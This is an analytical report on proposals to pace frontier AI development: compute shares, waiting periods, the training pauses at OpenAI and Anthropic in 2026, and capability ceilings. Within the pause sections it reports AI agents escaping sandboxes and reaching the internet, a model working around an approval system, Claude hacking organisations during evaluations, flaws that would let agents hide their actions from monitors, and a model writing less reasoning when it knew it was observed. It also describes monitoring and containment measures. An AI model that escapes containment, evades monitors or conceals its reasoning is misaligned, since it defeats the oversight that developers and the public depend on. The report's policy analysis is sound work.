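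### The Institute for Progress's alternative

The Institute for Progress would not set a minimum share now. Under the threshold approach that Fist and Khan outlined, companies could divide their compute as they liked until their research crossed a danger threshold. In its August 2026 report, the institute expects that automated research, even if paced, might improve AI much faster than it improves today.

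The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, would draft the thresholds. Its guidelines would specify what risk is unacceptable when AI does AI research, how much human oversight that research needs, and how to divide resources between improving models and controlling them. They would also include a plan for moving researchers and chips once a company crossed a threshold, without ruining the company. The institute doesn't think automation already justifies such a move, but it wants government and industry to have rehearsed the decision. It doesn't ask anyone to commit to the guidelines in advance.

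The AI Futures Project would require a fixed division of compute, whereas the institute prefers incentives but gives less detail about what they would be. Its clearest suggestion is that CAISI sign contracts with AI companies to support priority research, including subsidised compute for alignment teams. A subsidy large enough to change how a frontier company uses its chips could be very expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers, and still put most of its compute into research.

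Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. They propose five tests for any policy adopted now:

- It targets only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the risks never materialise.
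- It doesn't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It doesn't create a regulator that others are likely to misuse.

The 70% rule does well on the second test because it would give customers far more compute. Its fixed percentages also help with the fifth. It does badly on the first because it restricts harmless research as much as dangerous research, and on the third because years of slower progress would be a large loss if the risks turned out to be small.

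Fist and Khan think thresholds could also bring the two sides of the debate together. Someone who doubts that AI research will ever accelerate dangerously can accept a limit that applies only if it does.

Waiting for a threshold risks recognising it too late. The AI Futures Project, which proposes waiting for Automated Coder, warns that companies may pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that they have reached this one. The Institute for Progress itself asks how much time policymakers would have to decide if capability keeps growing exponentially.

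Much of the institute's programme therefore aims to detect problems in time to act on them. It would give CAISI at least $84 million a year and place some of its staff inside AI companies. It asks companies to publish voluntarily how they divide their compute between pretraining, RL, other research and commercial inference. The legal duties it proposes would cover risk management and incidents. According to the institute, neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack by its agents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress that month, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to say whether internal use of a model was involved.

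Voluntary figures would be too weak a basis for enforcing a 70% minimum, but they would help show what it would change. The institute's other recommendations do not require any company to reallocate compute today. They include better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, technology for verifying agreements, tighter controls on chip exports, and talks with China.

The two groups are closest to agreeing on small trials. The AI Futures Project would begin with a pilot that reserves 5% to 20% of compute for published safety research. A pilot at the lower end of that range would be a small burden on a company even if the risks proved small, and it would test whether publication can do what the full rule requires of it.

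## A waiting period before a new model may help build the next

Under a share rule, a company can still use its newest model for whatever research its remaining chips allow. A waiting period bars each new model from that research for a fixed time after its training ends, without limiting the company's chips. In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a 14-day wait at Anthropic and asked Congress to require a longer one of every frontier company.

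### Amodei's five principles

Amodei calls the essay an early outline of possible legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on a partisan blog that is hostile to him, goes through his five principles one by one:

- Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
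- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
- A waiting period acts as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
- An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without matching safety and security measures.

The waiting period is the one that depends most on the calendar. The others depend largely on somebody's judgement of risk.

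Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from liability, according to passages that thezvi quotes. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had pitched a narrower 37-page draft in Congress, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on the personal blog Tech Trenches. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part. Amodei's essay names no bill text or sponsor for the speed limit, so many details are still open.

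### Three versions of the rule

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to speed up the mathematics on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding, and that successor would do the same. Amodei thinks no company should do this, and he presents the waiting period as a principled way to draw a line between the two ends. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) quotes the proposal at length and responds for the AI Futures Project, which had suggested a much longer limit in August.

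| | Anthropic's own rule | Amodei's proposed law | AI Futures Project's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first | About nine months |
| Models covered | Each model that advances the frontier | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" | Every model, by age |
| Forbidden use | Research to make future models more capable | Improving the capabilities of future frontier models | Conducting or assisting any AI research |
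| Exemptions | Alignment, safety and security work | Probably narrow ones for the same work | Ideally testing, safety research and monitoring |
| Who could lengthen it | Anthropic | A qualified agency, "substantially" | The government |

Anthropic's waiting period starts when training ends, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. During that period, the company can still test the model or run it for customers. The AI Futures Project offers its age limit as an alternative to the 70% rule for outside customers.

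Release dates illustrate how far apart the three versions are. On 30 November, the 14-day rule would have let Anthropic's researchers use Claude Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier. A 60-day wait would have limited them to Opus 5.5, from September, and a 90-day wait to Fable 5.1, released exactly 90 days before. Under a nine-month limit, the newest released model sure to qualify would have been Opus 4.6, from February. Training ends before release, so somewhat newer models might also have qualified, including unreleased ones.

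### A delay inside the loop

A waiting period delays when a finished model starts to speed up work on its successor, whereas a late release does not. The delay therefore recurs in every development cycle, and it takes up a larger share of each cycle as cycles get shorter.

If a company finishes a new model every 42 days, a little less than Anthropic's recent average of 50 days between releases, and all work on the next model stops during the wait, a 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 56 days, a 75-day wait to 117 days, and a 270-day wait to 312 days. The company would go from nearly nine models a year to about six and a half, three, or just over one, respectively. These figures are an upper bound on the slowdown because they assume that all work stops. The table repeats the calculation for a slower company and a much faster one.

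| Cycle without a wait | With 14 days | With 75 days | With 270 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 182 days | 196 days (1.1×) | 257 days (1.4×) | 452 days (2.5×) |
| 42 days | 56 days (1.3×) | 117 days (2.8×) | 312 days (7.4×) |
| 7 days | 21 days (3×) | 82 days (12×) | 277 days (40×) |

A 75-day wait would barely slow a company that spends years developing each model, but it would considerably slow one whose AI could otherwise produce a successor every week.

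The wait also weakens the case for a runaway in which cycles shrink towards zero. Under a 60-day wait, the research done in any 60-day stretch relies on models that existed before it began, so improvements to the models during that stretch can't speed up the research done in it. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which slows a chain reaction without shutting it down.

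If the waiting period covers only newly trained models, developers can still immediately use better tools or cheaper ways to run old models to help build the next model.

### Why the real effect is smaller

Research continues during the wait. People keep working, the previous model keeps helping, and training runs that have already started carry on. The company loses only the extra help the new model would have given over the old one.

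Suppose the whole research effort, including its people, runs r times as fast with the new model as with the one before. During a wait of W days, the company does as much as it would have done in W/r days with the new model. As long as the wait ends before the next model is ready, it therefore adds

W × (1 − 1/r) days to each cycle.

If r is 1.5, a 14-day wait sets the company back 14 × (1 − 1/1.5), or 4.7 days. The company would lose all 14 days only if old models and people were useless. With longer waits, several finished models may be waiting at once, so researchers are using models more than one generation behind. The next table includes this effect, assuming that each model takes enough extra work to keep the cycle at 42 days if there is no wait.

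| Speed-up from each new model | Cycle with 14 days | With 75 days | With 270 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 43 days (1.02×) | 46 days (1.1×) | 56 days (1.3×) |
| 20% | 44 days (1.06×) | 54 days (1.3×) | 78 days (1.9×) |
| 50% | 47 days (1.1×) | 66 days (1.6×) | 111 days (2.6×) |
| 100% | 49 days (1.2×) | 80 days (1.9×) | 146 days (3.5×) |
| Upper bound | 56 days (1.3×) | 117 days (2.8×) | 312 days (7.4×) |

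The size of the effect thus depends mainly on how much better the newest model is at research than the one before it. On a simple reading of METR's central estimates, AI raised Anthropic's pace from about 1.2 to 2 times its old rate in roughly a year. That is about 6% per model over nearly nine 42-day cycles, so a 14-day wait would set progress back by less than a day per cycle. The staff polls are weak evidence, but they suggest a larger step, since a doubled productivity gain makes software progress about 46% faster in Greenblatt's formula. If steps of that size became normal, the same wait would set progress back by four or five days per cycle.

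The company could reduce the loss further by scheduling a training run during the wait, since a run takes about as long whichever model the researchers are using. The company will usually want to test a new model before wide internal use anyway, so part of the wait would usually happen even without a rule.

Two analyses put the rule into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland expects a 60-to-90-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. For this estimate, he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to an AI model. For Anthropic's 14-day wait, the corresponding delays are about 2 and 4 weeks. All these figures are medians of wide distributions.

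Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. They say the effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The two analyses broadly agree, but they use the same forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

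Both are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. If a straight line through Gould and Bostock's two results held for longer waits, a wait of about six months would produce a one-year delay, and the AI Futures Project's nine-month wait would produce a delay of roughly a year and a half. Those estimates extend far beyond the two points they are based on, and they were untested in the first ten months of 2026 because no company had such a rule.

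Still, a 14-day delay would have some effect if the model is right. Lifland calls it non-negligible as long as Anthropic keeps the rule while AI takes over its research, and he sees value in practising the technique. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei argues that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and says the company may lengthen the wait. The fairest criticism is probably that 14 days does little at the current pace and would matter mostly in an acceleration that Anthropic says it wants to prevent.

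The delay also comes later than under a share rule. Lifland estimates about 2 months of delay before AI research is fully automated and another 1.5 to 3 months afterward. The AI Futures Project likewise expects an age limit to allow faster progress than its compute shares while models are weak, and slower progress once they are strong. It still prefers a well-run limit on risk to either, because an age limit keeps slowing research even when nothing dangerous is happening.

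### Time to test, and release before internal use

The wait gives people time to study a model before it influences the next one. This matters because a model with hidden aims could, for example, write subtly faulty code for a safety test or train its successor to share those aims. According to the AI Futures Project, one benefit of an age limit is that it delays when AI capable of such sabotage starts taking part in research.

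The time needed depends on the test. METR's study of Anthropic took 78 days, though it was about the company's research pace, not one model's safety. Two weeks is enough for standard benchmarks and some attempts to provoke bad behaviour, but would leave little time to investigate a surprising result. The waiting rule also doesn't require the model to pass any test. If testers find a serious problem the day before the wait ends, they need some other power to keep the model out of research.

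The AI Futures Project also expects a "negative internal-public gap", in which the public gets a model before its developer may use it for research, the reverse of the usual order. With a nine-month waiting period, a company would have a strong reason to sell a finished model while it waited. Governments, researchers and competitors would then know roughly what kind of model was about to be used to help build the next one.

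A 14-day wait is unlikely to make companies release a model before using it to build the next one, since preparing a release can take longer than that. A longer wait would do so only for models that are safe to sell. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, so its most capable models could complete the wait without the public seeing them. The wait might also lead a company under commercial pressure to release a model before it is safe.

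Another claimed benefit is that the rule could win political support from people who doubt that AI will start to improve itself quickly. The rule has most effect if that happens, so they should expect little disruption and might accept it as insurance. This argument works well for a 60-day wait but is weaker for a nine-month one, which would slow research noticeably even if each new model made it only 20% faster.

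### What counts as research, and what counts as new

To apply the rule, someone has to decide whether a model's work helps to improve future models. Writing a new training algorithm clearly does. Fixing a bug in the software that schedules every job in the data centre, or writing a tool that researchers later use, is harder to classify. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these decisions with some practice.

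The exemption for safety work is harder to police. The new model may be the best available tool for finding its own flaws, so a rule against using it for that would waste the time the waiting period was meant to provide. But, as with the safety share, much of the exempt research can also make the next model more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety work, and that the essay doesn't say anyone will check that the 14-day wait is observed or publish a log of which jobs used the new model. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

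The AI Futures Project suggests two simpler options. A government could allow safety research only within the share of compute whose results a company must publish. Or it could drop the exemptions if companies abused them, though safety research would then have to use older models.

The law would also have to define "new." Amodei's proposed law would cover models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would need a baseline for comparison. Suppose the law treated a rise of five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index as significant. If it compared each model with the one before, a company could advance in four-point steps and never wait. Comparing each model with the best one that has already completed its wait would prevent this, but small upgrades would still be exempt until they added up to five points.

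An age limit avoids that question because it covers every model, but it raises the question of whether the waiting period restarts when developers put an existing model through more RL, as they often do. If every round restarts it, a small repair could put a model out of use for nine months. But if further training never restarts it, a company could pretrain a model once, wait, and then improve it a great deal without waiting again. The rule would also have to cover copies saved during training, or researchers could use an almost finished model before the waiting period began.

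Anthropic's pledge applies to the models it trains. A legal rule limited to a company's own models would let the company do its research with a rival's newest public release. The AI Futures Project's wording prevents this by forbidding research with any recent model, whoever built it.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball distinguishes weak recursion, in which AI is an input to better AI, from strong recursion, in which AI builds its successor alone. This distinction raises doubts about the purpose of such limits. Ball's essay, published on his blog Hyperdimensional about two weeks before Amodei's, doesn't respond to the waiting period, but it gives the best argument against restricting AI's role in research.

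Ball agrees that companies shouldn't hand control of AI development to AI and supports laws worldwide to prevent it, though he considers the risk fairly narrow. Weak recursion, by contrast, is how technology normally develops. For example, railways carried the materials for more railways, and programmers use software to write software. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people at Anthropic specified most of those tasks.

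He accepts that weak recursion could make AI considerably more dangerous within a year or so, including in chemical design and biomedicine. He thinks this justifies evaluators, audits, incident reports and strong cybersecurity, but not a ban on using AI to improve AI, because the same abilities could produce new medicines and materials. A ban could also harm safety, since every frontier company's safety plans rely on AI to monitor other AI, defend the company's networks and study how models work.

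A waiting period is much milder than a ban, because the company can keep using older models in its research and can use the newest one for exempt safety work. In the 6% row of the table, a 75-day wait slows the cycle by a tenth. Ball's objection is stronger against a nine-month wait, particularly one without exemptions.

But his distinction also exposes a weakness in Amodei's version. Amodei describes the wait as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but it regulates only when a model may do research, not how independently it works. After 90 days, a model could legally build its successor alone, and 90 days later that successor could do the same. A law against strong recursion would have to require people to understand and approve the important decisions. This requirement is closer to what both men say they want, but it is harder to verify than a waiting period because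 staff can approve an AI's plans without really reading them.

### The regulator's power

Some critics worry more about the agency in charge than about AI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, considers the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the incumbents to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Hot Air adds that many outside evaluators have close financial or personal ties to Anthropic, so a law requiring them would extend the company's influence over its competitors.

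Most of this is an objection to the power to block models, which is a separate principle. A fixed wait gives officials little room for favouritism, since every company waits the same length of time. The agency's power to lengthen the wait "substantially" gives them more. A 60-day wait is a modest delay, but an agency that could extend it to several years would in effect decide whether frontier research continued. Congress could set a maximum, require published reasons for each increase, and apply every increase to all companies equally. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions about blocking models, and the same would make sense for decisions to lengthen the wait.

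Whether the wait itself protects incumbents depends on which models it covers. If it covers only models that advance the industry's frontier, a company that is catching up could use its new models at once while the leader waited, which would help challengers. If it covers any model that improves on the same company's previous one, challengers must wait too, and Tech Trenches is right that a newly listed giant can bear such costs more easily than a smaller lab.

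The definition of a frontier model matters for the same reason. Hot Air reprints a complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, when today's frontier models take about 10²⁷ to train. A waiting period with that threshold could apply to companies far behind the leaders.

The wait is significant for the leading companies, but less so than a delay to release would be. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Freedom Bunker concludes that a 60-to-90-day wait would be a large share of any company's lead. That would be true of a delay to release, but under this rule a company can sell its new model from the first day, and its rivals face the same wait with theirs.

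## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

By the end of November 2026, no law had imposed a cap, a share rule or a waiting period on a frontier company, but OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily stopped training several times that year. These pauses are the only real trials of halting frontier training so far. They are poor experiments because each company chose what to stop, for how long, and what to publish.

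| Pause | When | What stopped | What went on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, RL for coming models | Two weeks, announced 18 August | RL on the latest models intended for release | Other research and training, customer products |
| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | That run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic, RL environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Higher-risk environments | Training in other environments |
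| OpenAI, wider pause | 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Security tests of the research systems |
| Anthropic, next pretraining run | November to January, at least six weeks | The start of the run | Smaller-scale research, releases of existing models |

### OpenAI's summer pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service it used for training that provided containers, which are closed-off software environments where a model can run code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored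 a restricted way to run code, then reviewed its workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. However, OpenAI said in a separate post that it had paused the internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after the model learned to work around an approval system.

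OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. For the largest run, it wanted evidence from smaller runs that the model behaved as intended and that the safeguards worked. It didn't say how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, gives 28 August as the end of the hold.

Most other work continued. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the company had not paused all research or all training, and had not paused any customer products. But on 18 August many Astra workloads had yet to be moved to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work first in the queue.

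GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, six days after the largest run got the go-ahead, so that run is very unlikely to have contributed to it. If the hold delayed any model, it was probably a later one.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped the affected training run. OpenAI also said it would pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. This pause was much broader than the one in August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

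OpenAI then had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. The company says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It resumed RL and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. Its description of the restart doesn't mention pretraining, so it is unclear whether that had stopped too.

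OpenAI itself judged when the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported several other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

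### What GPT-6.2 Astra shows about the pause

While training was paused, OpenAI also dropped a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 19 November, when Zvi wrote that it matched Anthropic's Fable on the Epoch Capabilities Index and trailed it by three points on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. So OpenAI released a new flagship at most seven weeks after it restarted training.

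GPT-6.2 Astra came out between 6 and 24 days later than OpenAI's recent pace would suggest. OpenAI's releases had been 53 days apart on average, which would have put the successor to GPT-6 Astra on 26 October. But the earlier gaps ranged from 28 to 113 days, so a delay this small could easily be due to chance rather than the 11-day pause.

The sequence shows that a frontier company can stop RL on its best models for a week and a half, restart, and still be near the front two months later. Outsiders can't tell how much progress OpenAI lost, because they don't know when it had planned to release GPT-6.2 Astra or how good the model would have been without the pause. GPT-6.2 may be GPT-6.1 with more training, in which case much of the work came before 20 September. Dropping GPT-6.1, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, may also have affected customers more than the pause did. A tie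 with Anthropic is a weak test of how much progress OpenAI lost, because Anthropic had been holding back some of its own work.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's summer pause also followed security incidents. On 30 July the company announced that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks and tools for a model to practise with, so a company can suspend some environments and keep training in the rest.

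METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. That finding covers a year that includes this pause, so the pause evidently didn't keep the company from moving fast. No one knows how much faster it would have moved without the pause.

The second delay began in November and moved the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model back by at least six weeks, to January. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic had already told investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October that it was delaying a new base model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei later gave better alignment as a reason too.

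Anthropic has held back finished models as well. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. By the end of November, Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Delaying internal deployment slows research in the same way as the 14-day rule, while delaying public release does not.

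### Why a pause may cost less time than it lasts

When a company stops one stage of development, the other stages can continue. If it has one model in RL and the next in pretraining, a two-week pause in RL delays the first model by two weeks, but the second still finishes pretraining on schedule. Staff can spend the two weeks planning the next run and using the idle chips for small experiments.

Some of the lost time then comes back as better methods. Amodei acknowledges in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research continues during the pretraining delay and will make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A rough calculation with the growth rates used earlier for a cap on training runs gives an idea of the size. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, six weeks of research make training

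3^(6/52) ≈ 1.14 times as efficient.

The January run would thus start six weeks late but get about 14% more out of the same chips. If effective compute at the frontier otherwise grows 15-fold a year, that 14% is worth

6 × log 3 ÷ log 15 ≈ 2.4 weeks of progress.

The net loss would be about three and a half weeks. It could be smaller if Anthropic has more chips by January and uses them to make the run larger. It could also be bigger, because the calculation assumes research continues at full speed, but Anthropic has moved some of its senior technical leaders to other work.

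A pause also sets a company back less if staff spend it on work they would have had to do anyway. OpenAI would have had to fix its research environments before it trained much stronger models in them, so the September pause saved time later to the extent that it brought that work forward. The pause then set OpenAI back only by the work that staff could have done while training continued, and outsiders cannot estimate how much that was.

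But the safeguards can keep slowing a company down after the pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. In the extreme case where generating attempts takes all the compute in an RL run, a ten-week run would take twelve weeks on the same chips. The extra two weeks are as long as the August pause, and they would recur with every run of that length. Counting only the days when training was paused could therefore understate the slowdown as easily as overstate it.

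### What the companies did with the time

OpenAI spent much of its pause on containment. It now requires stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model, and it removed shared services that might let a break-in spread. Before the summer, it mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and its main RL runs, and didn't cover every run with tools. In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

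Other companies also benefited. In its September tests, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool built into much popular web software. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers have since released updated versions.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists what Anthropic has been doing:

- It moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others.
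- It built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make the weights harder to steal.
- It is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write.
- It assesses the safety of significant new algorithms, and how easy the resulting models will be to monitor, before using them in training.

The last of these could outlast the delay and slow the company more, because it applies to the improvements that make new models better.

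Anthropic also reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This total is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues were serious. Amodei says AI-driven searches for vulnerabilities are finding issues on this scale across the industry. If so, the total partly reflects better search tools, and Anthropic would have wanted to fix most of these issues even without a delay.

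A few weeks gave staff time for a lot of engineering but didn't settle whether the models themselves were safe. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the non-profit 80,000 Hours, points to the tests of Astra before its September release. The model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. A pause with a fixed end date suits repairing a network, which staff can finish, much better than developing a reliable test for a model that recognises tests, because nobody yet knows how long that would take.

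### What the pauses cost

Both companies say caution has hurt them competitively. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to frontier research. In a statement published hours after Amodei's November essay, it said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He has also claimed that Anthropic gave up revenue or large parts of its lead many times.

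These claims are plausible, but no independent body has measured any of the costs. To do so, an assessor would need the original schedule, the actual one, and a record of what the chips and staff did in the meantime. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. It still accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is a fair reason to think the delay happened, but it doesn't show what the delay cost.

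Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of whether investors expected a heavy loss from the delay. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and investors who expected such a loss would presumably have sold. But the prospectus had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier, and the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy.

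Anthropic's sales also continued as usual. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, after deciding on the delay. Postponing a pretraining run affects what a company can sell many months later, so the effect on sales may not be visible until well into 2027, and by then it will be hard to separate from the effects of other changes.

### Whether one company can keep slowing alone

Every week a company holds back alone, Rodriguez writes, its rivals can release something better and attract customers, investors and researchers. So each company may agree that everyone should slow down and still not want to go first. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. But the 2025 version of its safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

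Rodriguez expects the problem to get worse as AI takes over research. Today, a month's pause gives competitors a lead of about a month. If AI did all of a competitor's research, the competitor could make as much progress in that month as it now makes in several. The paused company might still reach the same point only a month later, if its own AI worked as fast once it restarted. But the gap in capability during that month would be much larger, and the leader could use it to win customers or raise money for chips. A pause of a given length therefore becomes more damaging to the company that pauses during the period when people most want a pause.

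Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American frontier companies are close to one another and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. By his figures, a six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. A company six months ahead would keep most of its lead after one such delay, but four would use up nearly all of it if nobody else slowed down. Two would use up nearly all of a three-month lead over an American rival. These estimates count every week of delay as lost, so they are somewhat too pessimistic if research continues in the meantime.

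Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and thinks Amodei understates the lead over China. He has less faith that companies will be willing to use that lead. In 2026, companies paused for weeks but none tried to pause for a year, which is compatible with both positions.

Amodei also argues that restraint by one company spreads to others. When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi objects that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead pushes others to race too, which isn't worth it if its safety practices are still inadequate.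 The pauses are weak evidence for Amodei's view, since OpenAI stopped training after its own agents broke out rather than in response to Anthropic's example.

OpenAI draws a different lesson and wants shared standards, so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. In its November statement, it complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs are making comparable ones. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called in August for tools to coordinate pacing across labs and countries. On 19 November, the leads among US labs were small, with Google's new Gemini 4 Neon one point behind GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index.

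## Ceilings on capability and on risk

The shared standards that OpenAI asks for are ceilings. Under a ceiling, a company can use as many chips and as much help from AI as it likes, but it may not take its models past a set level until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. A cap on training runs, a compute share or a waiting period instead limits what a company puts into its research.

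### OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki proposed a ceiling on capability on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expanded on it eight days later, a few hours after Amodei published his own plan, according to Diario TI. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and would raise them as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They would limit even a perfectly aligned AI, because one vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control.

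At the first threshold, OpenAI would mainly ask whether people can still monitor the model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Developers now rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of bad behaviour. These monitors help only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Pachocki suggests that a successor to them could be the milestone that lets developers go past the first threshold.

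Most of the other details are undecided. Pachocki set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he also left open what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it. Altman and Brockman didn't name a penalty either. Because these details are missing, a company could endorse everything proposed so far without giving anything up.

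### What perplexity measures

OpenAI's main measure would be perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", used alongside other evaluations. To calculate it, a developer gives a model text that it hasn't seen before and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N).

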